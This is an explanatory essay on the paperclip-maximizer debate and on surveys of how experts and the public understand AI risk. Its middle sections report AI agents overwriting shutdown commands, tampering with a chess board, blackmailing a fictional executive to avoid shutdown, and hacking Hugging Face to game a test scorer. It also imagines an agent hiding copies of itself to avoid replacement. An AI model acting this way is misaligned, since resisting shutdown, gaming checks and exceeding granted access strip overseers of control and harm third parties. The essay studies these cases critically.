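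The exchange shows that engineers at a rich and sophisticated company can make the mistake Pinker considers too stupid to worry about. It also partly supports him, because the company noticed the problem and changed the objective. The paperclip story rules this out by assuming that nobody can correct the machine.

Pinker's point about testing concerns how likely people are to build a dangerous machine, so both theses could be true even if careful engineers never built one. He and Russell disagree less about that likelihood than their tone suggests. Russell said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and respond to them. He added that Bostrom does not consider the paperclip scenario one of the likelier ways for humanity to end.

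Pinker and Russell disagree more about whether such stories are worth telling. Pinker fears that the stories distract clever people from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. He asked whether people should also guard against the evolution of toxic killer gerbils, if even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention. Russell replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding the gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether that was a good idea.

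### One goal or a thousand

Pinker also faults the designers for giving the machine a single goal. He said in the debate that nobody builds even a simple product this way. A car has to get from one place to another quickly, but its makers also give it brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter.

Russell called the number of goals "a complete red herring". A machine with several goals must still weigh them against one another to choose what to do, which produces a single ranking of possible futures. The risk depends on whether that ranking leaves out anything people care about.

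A hypothetical example shows why an omission can be so damaging. Suppose an AI has resources to divide among ten things that people value, but its designers listed only nine of them. Spending on the tenth adds nothing to the AI's score, while spending the same amount on one of the other nine would add something, so the AI spends nothing on the tenth. The tenth would also get nothing if the designers had listed only one of the other nine.

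Russell's example of a value designers would omit is the colour of the sky. Nobody would put it on a list of human values, because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned the sky orange with pink stripes. He estimates that for every thousand items designers include, they probably leave out a million that they should have included.

Longer lists do help, as Russell concedes. Something left off the list may also be safe because it doesn't compete for resources or because a listed item depends on it. A machine that had to keep people healthy, for example, would have a reason to keep the air clean even if nobody had mentioned air. Pinker is right that the frightening stories all use a single goal, but Russell can drop that simplification and keep his conclusion. The objection weakens the example, but the two still disagree about how complete a list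 of goals would have to be in practice.

### Machines without a survival instinct

Pinker accepts the orthogonality thesis, which he called in the debate a "fancy-schmancy" name for the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence. His own case against robot uprisings depends on the thesis. He argues that people combine intelligence with a desire to dominate because they evolved through competition, but that an engineer could design a brilliant machine that resembled the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who cheerfully barbecue themselves for humans to eat.

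He rejects the other thesis, at least as it applies to survival. He points out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that a honeybee dies when it stings because evolution shaped it to protect the colony rather than itself. LeCun similarly argues that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in.

Russell answers that the machine does not need an instinct for self-preservation, because being switched off would defeat whatever goal it had. An iPhone isn't a counterexample, because it makes no plans that water could interfere with. The bee fits Bostrom's thesis rather well, which is that survival is useful for most goals but not for every goal in every situation. The ending of *Universal Paperclips* illustrates such an exception. Pinker's examples refute only the stronger claim that an intelligent system must always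 preserve itself.

In Scientific American, Michael Shermer raises a related objection, arguing that a computer that wanted to convert the world into paperclips would have to have emotions. A reply in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that warnings against treating machines as human are among the most common points in the AI safety literature. In the paperclip example, "wanting" means only that the machine chooses actions by how many paperclips they will produce. A satellite navigation system "wants" the shortest route in much the same sense.

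Pinker and LeCun nevertheless dispute one of the theses, not just the paperclip example. Gallow and Thorstad have since made better arguments on the same side, because they ask which agents would seek survival or power and how far those agents would go.

### "It would know what we meant"

Pinker also argues that working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, so engineers could not build a superintelligence and forget to include this ability. A robot would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it only in a television comedy, he writes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Russell quotes, similarly argues that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people gave it would also understand the problems it was causing them.

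People who defend the paperclip scenario usually agree that the machine would understand what people want, but reply that understanding this is different from caring about it. Russell says the machine in Brooks's example may be fully aware of the trouble it causes for humans, but its goal does not count that as trouble. He compares it to a self-driving car, which would not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it became a better driver.

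In the debate, Pinker replied that a machine that relentlessly pursued one goal would be "self-evidently unintelligent". Russell thought Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as people would wish. A superintelligence would then be safe by definition, but engineers still don't know how to build one. The definition also fits badly with Pinker's own view that being smart is not the same as wanting something.

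A better version of the objection is that engineers could make "do what we mean" the goal, so that the machine would use all its understanding to serve people. But engineers have to instil the goal before the machine is clever enough to help define it, so they have to use a stand-in, such as whether human testers approve of an answer. A cleverer machine may later see that approval and real helpfulness differ, but if its goal is approval, it has no reason to change.

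Language models have reduced this difficulty. They learn a great deal about what people mean from vast amounts of text. When companies then train them to be helpful, they can use the concept of helpfulness the model already has instead of defining it from scratch. They still have to find out whether the model has adopted that concept or a similar one, such as saying whatever testers like to hear.

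Pinker and Brooks have a strong case against retellings in which a brilliant machine misunderstands plain English, but not against Bostrom's version.

### A goal too stupid to keep

One objection is that a machine might understand its goal and still abandon it on reflection. Many people find it hard to believe that a mind capable of conquering the world would never notice that paperclips are not worth the effort. Bostrom's standard reply is that the machine would judge any new goal by its present one.

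The philosopher Steve Petersen makes the most careful attempt to get around this reply. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), he argues from premises that Bostrom mostly accepts that a superintelligence would have a fair chance of reasoning its way to ethics.

He begins by pointing out that "make as many paperclips as possible" is not a clear goal. Do staples count? Does a paperclip count if it is 20 nanometres long and could never hold paper, or if it exists only in a computer simulation? Must there be any paper left for it to hold? If a paperclip must have a chance of being useful, the machine becomes much less threatening, because it needs a world with paper and people in it.

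Programmers could not settle all such questions in advance, so Petersen concludes that the machine would have to learn what its final goal is. This leads to a puzzle he calls Hume's dilemma. A machine can learn an instrumental goal by checking whether it serves a final goal. But if it corrects its final goal by a further standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal. If it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has not learned anything.

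Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, meaning how well the machine's beliefs and goals fit together. People seem to use a similar standard when they work out what they really want from life. Scrooge becomes a better man by valuing warmth over money, and saying that he wanted happiness all along tells us little.

Petersen next considers planning over time, returning to Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. In a more detailed version, borrowed from the philosopher Sharon Street, a woman called Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to carry her to the hospital. Her conflict with her future self suggests to Petersen that a coherent planner has to treat its future selves as partners.

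It is often unclear which future versions of a program are the same individual, because a program can copy itself, swap memories or change its design. Bostrom himself suggests that it may make more sense to follow a goal as it passes from one program to the next than to count separate individuals. Petersen argues that if the machine regards its successors as continuing its project, it should also see itself as continuing the project of the people who designed it. It can work out why they would want more paperclips and why they would not want too many. Other people's goals shaped its designers, so it ends up trying to reconcile everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this kind of reasoning more or less is ethics.

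The backward step, from successors to designers, is the weakest. A paperclip maximizer cares about its successors because they will make paperclips. Its designers have already had their effect, and learning what they hoped for does not produce more paperclips. Evolution similarly shaped humans to have descendants, yet many people who understand this use contraception. Coherence alone does not require kindness either. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

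Petersen has a stronger case about machines that are still learning. Bostrom assumes in his reply that the machine has a definite goal to protect, but a machine unsure of its goal may have reason to listen to people. Russell hopes to use this by deliberately building machines that know they are uncertain about what humans want. But he expects this to take a great deal of research, and he warns that such a machine might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Petersen hopes that something similar would happen without anyone arranging it.

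He estimates a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. His claims may each be plausible, but all of them have to be true. For example, six independent claims that were each 82 per cent likely would all hold only about 30 per cent of the time. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If engineers could specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy, shape and range of sizes, and this was enough to get a superintelligence started, "we would still be in serious trouble".

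Unlike most objections to the paperclip scenario, Petersen's challenges orthogonality, at least as a guide to what to expect. He allows that a clever machine could have a worthless goal but gives reason to think this somewhat less likely. Even if he is right, there is still a 70 per cent chance that intelligence will not bring ethics with it.

### Nobody would build one

A simpler complaint is that there is no demand for a paperclip maximizer. Pinker remarks that people don't need more efficient paperclip manufacturing. In *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's complaint, one participant feared that readers would dismiss the whole risk along with the example.

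Others looked for a goal that somebody might really choose. One suggested that if developers made a very stupid mistake, it would more likely involve maximising "happiness" than a physical product. Another proposed the goal of predicting the next word, which language models learn to do, though he wasn't sure it would go wrong in the same way. A third argued that the choice of object doesn't matter, because any such machine lacks the goals of never harming anyone, obeying people and shutting down when told to, so its makers have in effect designed it without an off switch.

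Some critics object that nobody would want so many paperclips. The usual reply is that the makers intended a different goal and the machine ended up pursuing paperclips instead. This answers the objection, but it needs evidence that training can go wrong on that scale, which the example doesn't provide.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a more general objection in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015). He agrees with Bostrom that machines will probably far surpass humans, and he thinks the arguments for an existential risk have "some logical foundation". But he complains that Bostrom and Yudkowsky show that a terrible outcome is possible and then discuss it as if they had shown it to be likely. Bostrom's footnote about logical possibility protects his formal thesis from this charge, but not the paperclip story, which has no such footnote.

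Goertzel also thinks the danger is limited to machines that maximise a reward. He prefers a theory by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, in which an intelligent system organises itself in response to its surroundings and keeps outgrowing its earlier form. Such a system might well lose interest in paperclips, but nothing in this description implies that its next interest would be better for people. An open-ended machine would therefore be harder to predict and not necessarily safer.

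### Language models that do as they are asked

The most common objection today is that the AI systems people use are not paperclip maximizers. A language model learns from text, then from human judgements of its answers, and no programmer gives it one fixed goal. It usually does what its users intend. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that theories of instrumental convergence mainly concern agents trained by reinforcement learning, the kind of machine Goertzel worries about.

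The contrast is less sharp than it was, because companies now train language models with reinforcement learning too. In one common method, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. The reward is a definite score, much like a count of paperclips. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 paper by He and colleagues, examined whether such training makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The 2026 paper on self-preservation groups this study with tests that make a model choose between its own benefit and that of humans.

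Tests like these can catch a model saying something alarming, but they cannot easily show why it said it. A model may have learned to describe AIs that refuse to be switched off from the many stories about them in its training data. To show that a model resists shutdown as a means to another goal, researchers would have to vary whether survival helps it reach that goal. A model whose only goal is to get its task done should resist less when the task is finished or when another system is ready to take over. If it resists just as much, either survival is a goal in itself or the model is repeating a pattern from its training.

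*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI "scheming" with the earlier search for language in apes, describes two of the best-known experiments. In one, researchers told AI agents to play chess against Stockfish, a much stronger program. The agents occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially when the researchers had told them they could not win by normal play. In the other, models received an instruction to shut down while working through a series of maths problems. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when researchers had explicitly told them not to.

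In the chess result, the goal led the model to use means that nobody had suggested, although the remark about normal play may have sounded like a hint. The maths result fits Bostrom's argument more closely, since shutting down would have left the problems unsolved. It is also a counterexample to the claim that language models follow intent, because the instruction was clear. But a model that has learned to finish what it starts might behave this way without any plan to stay in existence.

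More recent tests are designed to be more systematic. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) measures how often AI agents resist shutdown or acquire resources, using 168 samples for each model. If the samples were independent and a model did so in 10 per cent of them, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. The benchmark also counts related shortcuts that, by the paper's own account, may not strictly fall under the instrumental convergence thesis, so a high overall rate could come partly from ordinary corner-cutting.

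The 2026 study of self-preservation bias tests for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. For example, a model might recommend replacing any program that a newer one outperforms, but give reasons to keep the older program when the model itself is that program. An advantage of this kind of test is that the model's own decisions provide the standard of comparison, although the test doesn't show where the bias it reveals came from.

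*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (October 2026) examines the link between instrumental convergence and reinforcement learning. It compares checkpoints of the language model OLMo-3, which are copies saved at different stages of training. This is a sensible approach because finished models from different companies differ in too many ways. In one prompt, an AI helping to organise a climate conference has the primary goal of ensuring the greatest possible benefit for climate action, and it must describe how it would handle a situation that might tempt it to deceive people. Another language model scores the answer from 0 to 1 for instrumental convergence. The scores therefore depend on a second AI's judgement, and they measure a model's stated behaviour, which may differ from its behaviour when it has real tools.

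Language models weaken the paperclip example as a description of how people build AI, but they don't refute either thesis, since Bostrom never claimed that every intelligent system would have one simple goal. Experiments are needed to find out how far instrumental convergence applies to language models, though a model that behaves well in an artificial scenario may still behave badly during a long task.

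### What OpenAI's agents were after

One such task produced the closest thing so far to a real example. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

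The agents were apparently trying to do well on the test. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that they found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheats. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a company blog post, METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 took part in the attack.

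This incident has the same structure as the paperclip story, because the agents broke into another company's computers as a means to a narrow aim. OpenAI did not ask them to attack Hugging Face, and the investigators did not trace the attack to any hostility towards it. The incident also counts against two of Pinker's arguments. He relied on engineers to test a system before giving it any power, but here the damage happened during a test. He also wrote in 2018 that no AI program had made a move towards taking over the laboratory. These agents did not take over OpenAI, but they acted together outside its control.

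An agent that tries to get a scorer to accept a cheat presumably has some idea that the scorer is not supposed to reward its answer, so the attack is hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding. Such an attack is good evidence that a language model can understand a task and still pursue something its makers did not intend.

The incident is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence as a general thesis, because all of these agents were working on the same test. They were also solving hacking problems, so breaking into a computer was a more obvious option than it would have been for an agent booking flights. The reported motive concerns the scorer, not survival or a lasting supply of resources. It also doesn't show whether the agents valued a high score for its own sake or whether training had only given them a habit of chasing scores.

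The motive is a reconstruction by investigators who had six days and relied heavily on the agents' own records. Of the transcripts they examined, 7 per cent were spoofed, according to noze.

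## What surveys and tests show about public and expert understanding

Critics and defenders of the paperclip scenario have mostly guessed how people react to it. Pinker, for example, fears that such stories distract people from real dangers. No published study appears to have tested these guesses on the paperclip scenario itself. But researchers have asked AI experts whether they know one of the two theses behind it, and have measured how the public responds to other arguments and stories about AI risk.

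### What AI experts know

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) About two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied.

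Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety. "Scalable oversight" means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people.

| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

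Twenty-one per cent of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, which the abstract misreports as the share who "had heard of" it. Another 16 per cent must have known a little about it, so at least 37 per cent had heard of it. It was still less familiar than Markov random fields, a specialised statistical tool of which 41 per cent knew no more than the name.

In the same survey, 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, which people can believe without knowing the name for the idea. Some may have worked out Bostrom's argument for themselves, while others may have been thinking of films, and the word "drive" fits both.

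Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were slightly more worried. Familiarity with the concept had a correlation of −0.23 with agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Among experts who knew the concept, 29 per cent expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

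Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The roughly ten safety researchers in the sample could account for much of the correlation too. Most of them came through a Cambridge fellowship programme on AI safety, and they disagreed far more strongly than the academics with the claim that people overstate the risks.

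These results cannot show what effect the paperclip example had. The familiarity questions did not cover paperclips or the orthogonality thesis, and the survey did not establish where people had learned about instrumental convergence. An expert may have learned the term from a textbook, or may know the paperclip story without having heard the term.

The survey also included an experiment in which each expert read one of four randomly assigned passages. Russell's passage summarised the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was a vivid story set in the near future. Another was an older warning about technology in general, and the last was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no clear effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment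 could have missed a small or moderate difference.

### Ten arguments and a decoy

For AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, two researchers polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, including 500 in the main round. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or take away most of humanity's power. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was and estimated the chance again.

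In the main round, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 per cent (apparently percentage points), from a starting average of 24.

The researchers also included a decoy, presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven texts, though it was among the least effective at raising their estimates. Readers' ratings of how convincing they find an explanation may therefore not show whether it changed their views.

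None of the arguments in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is about paperclips. The closest, about "competent non-aligned agents", holds that people will build capable AI systems that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and lose control of the future to them. In AI Impacts' poll, this argument raised readers' estimates of the risk less than arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did. That ranking slightly favours stories like Stross's, about companies, over Bostrom's, but each argument had only about 45 readers, and AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy".

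Counterarguments made a larger difference. In the first round, which paired each argument with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. Newspaper readers often read the paperclip story alongside a sceptic's reply, so testing the story alone might overstate its effect in the press.

### News items, before and after

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public more aware of threats to human survival, tested seven articles and videos that people might come across. It showed each one to a different group of 50 Americans and questioned them before and after.

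When asked again to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, about 30 to 52 per cent of each group ranked AI higher or mentioned it for the first time. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose by about 4 to 11 points, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. The 11-point rise came from an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* that called for shutting AI development down. Another *Time* article, on uncontrollable AI, raised the estimate by only about 4 points, so trust in the magazine can't explain the difference.

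These effects are much larger than those in the AI Impacts poll, but the study had no control group that read something unrelated. People who have just read about AI and extinction will naturally think of AI when asked again what could cause extinction. Their answers show that they noticed the subject but don't show whether they could explain the danger.

None of the 14 items in this study and the one before it mentions paperclips in its title, though some may use the example in the text. Even if they do, the results could not isolate its effect, because the Observatory measured the effect of whole items.

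### The nearest thing to a paperclip test

Noah Wilson, who teaches the public about AI risk, came closest to testing the argument behind the paperclip maximizer. He randomly assigned 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives, to read one of four short texts. The first reported experts' concerns, and the second compared humanity to an eight-year-old who must hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company. The third was a story about people gradually losing control to AI. The fourth explained that AI takes goals literally and that many goals call for the same means.

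That fourth text tells most of the paperclip story without mentioning paperclips. It refers to King Midas and the genie in the lamp, then imagines an AI with the goal of designing a nuclear power plant. The AI seeks more computing power and resists being turned off, "not because it wants to live, but to succeed at its assigned goal". As in the popular paperclip story, the danger comes from a badly stated goal.

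Overall, 79 per cent of readers said they had become more concerned. The text on literal goals raised concern least, by an average of 1.24 on Wilson's scale, and the story of gradual loss of control raised it most, by 1.88. This hints that the argument about literal goals is harder to put across than a realistic story, but the differences between the four texts were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.18).

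Wilson also reports effect sizes of 0.228 for concern and 0.176 for support for regulation, and treats them as evidence that the texts influenced readers, but they only measure how much the four groups differed from one another. With four groups of 25, chance alone would typically produce a value of about 0.18, so the figure for regulation is not evidence of a difference. If the true effect size for concern were 0.228, he would have needed a little over 200 readers to have a good chance of detecting it.

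He also asked people only afterwards whether the reading had changed their minds. Many will have guessed which answer he was hoping for.

### Message tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned Americans to read one of five sets of articles and kept the 815 people who passed a reading test. Four sets described language models or recommendation systems, either in human terms ("how they think") or in mechanical ones. The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. The paperclip story's effect may therefore depend more on its content than on its description of a machine that "wants" things, which has drawn complaints. However, these four sets were neutral explanations rather than warnings.

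The fifth set, which 97 people read, was about catastrophe. It included the argument for instrumental convergence and described an experiment by Anthropic in which its model Claude tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. Afterward, readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's effect on society had changed than if they hadn't. For confidence in safety testing, the ratio was 37.

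The packet made readers gloomier, but it is unclear whether its explanation of why a machine might resist control changed their views on whether people would lose control of AI, the topic closest to the paperclip argument. Hou and colleagues used different statements about control before and after the reading, which makes a shift harder to detect.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band, but the average rose by only about six points. Nine of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the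 ten self-described experts raised theirs.

Soares was the speaker and co-authored the study. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group, so the result is weak evidence about the general public. It does suggest that a test of the paperclip story should analyse newcomers separately.

Campaigners have looked for messages that avoid thought experiments. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. In their test with 1,063 respondents, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people.

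In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions to messages as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the message that worked with all four groups began with current problems such as jobs and privacy, then described OpenAI's agents escaping their test environment and hacking Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe. Campaigners who once needed an imaginary machine to illustrate the danger can now cite a real incident, but the focus groups can't show how much of the message's appeal came from that incident.

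Political scientists at the University of Zurich tested Pinker's worry about distraction more directly. In three online experiments, they showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some headlines portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk and others described present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, reports that the headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about current harms. That counts against the idea that frightening stories crowd out readers' other worries. The experiments did not examine whether governments and funders might still neglect present harms.

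### Attention after the book, the game and ChatGPT

Search data might show whether interest in the paperclip maximizer followed Bostrom's book, the browser game or ChatGPT, but nobody seems to have published such an analysis. Google Trends, the usual source, would give only a partial answer. As AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* explains, it reports searches as a percentage of the peak on the graph rather than as a count. The results would also include many searches by people looking for stationery or for tips on winning the game.

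Press coverage is rougher evidence. Know Your Meme lists seven outlets that covered the game Universal Paperclips, and says some technology publications used it to write about the dangers of AI. This coverage shows that the game prompted journalists to mention the paperclip maximizer, but not how many readers looked it up.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026) measures public awareness better. It repeats the question about three possible causes of extinction and counts anybody who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware.

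| Date | Share of Americans who mentioned AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026, after the summer's incidents | 34% |

With about 300 people in a survey, the margin of error on the last figure is roughly five points. The rise from 24 per cent is therefore probably real, though the participants came from an online panel and some didn't take the questions seriously.

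The series starts too late to show what effect the book or the game had. But in December 2022, eight years after the book and five after the game, 93 per cent of respondents did not mention AI, so neither had made it a cause of extinction that most Americans readily thought of. The share who mentioned AI rose after ChatGPT's release and again in 2026, which the Observatory tentatively attributes to faster progress in AI and to that summer's incidents. Someone who knew the paperclip story but found it far-fetched would have counted as unaware, so the figures measure how seriously people take the risk as well as whether they have heard of it.

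### An experiment with paperclips

A direct test would randomly assign people to read one of four texts. The first would tell the paperclip story, including Bostrom's reasons why the AI would get rid of humans: they might switch it off, and their bodies contain atoms it could make into paperclips. The second would tell a realistic story, perhaps about an AI agent that hides copies of itself because its operators plan to replace it before it finishes a task. The third would explain the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses without a story. The fourth would cover a harmless topic, such as AI and music, to measure how much people's answers change just from being asked about AI.

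The first three texts would have to make the same claims at about the same length and in a similar tone. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers drafted stories with ChatGPT and then edited them to be similarly consistent. A larger study could also split the paperclip readers between a version with a careless factory owner and one in which training goes wrong.

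Questions about an unfamiliar machine would test comprehension fairly, because no group would have read about it. A test could describe a superintelligence that wants only to calculate digits of pi, then ask three questions. Would it have a reason to stop people switching it off? Would it give up its goal if it became more intelligent? If it harmed people, would it do so because it hated them, because it had a fault, or because they were in the way? Readers who had learned only that paperclip factories are dangerous would do badly.

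Hou and colleagues dropped people who failed their reading test. Researchers should not do the same with people who fail these questions, because if the paperclip story confused more readers than the others did, dropping the confused readers would hide that result. A separate question about a trivial detail could identify people who hadn't read the text.

Questions about ridicule should be separate from questions about concern, because a person can laugh at a story and still be worried by it. Participants could rate how silly the text was, how seriously they would take somebody who feared such an outcome, and whether they would repeat the story to a colleague. Everyone should answer the questions about concern in the same format, since AI Impacts found that sliders, buttons and text boxes produced different estimates.

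A study comparing readers' understanding of different texts would need about 390 people per text, or nearly 1,600 for four texts, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups if 50 per cent of one and 60 per cent of the other answered a comprehension question correctly. Asking the same questions a month later would show whether people who remembered the paperclips also remembered why the machine harmed anyone.
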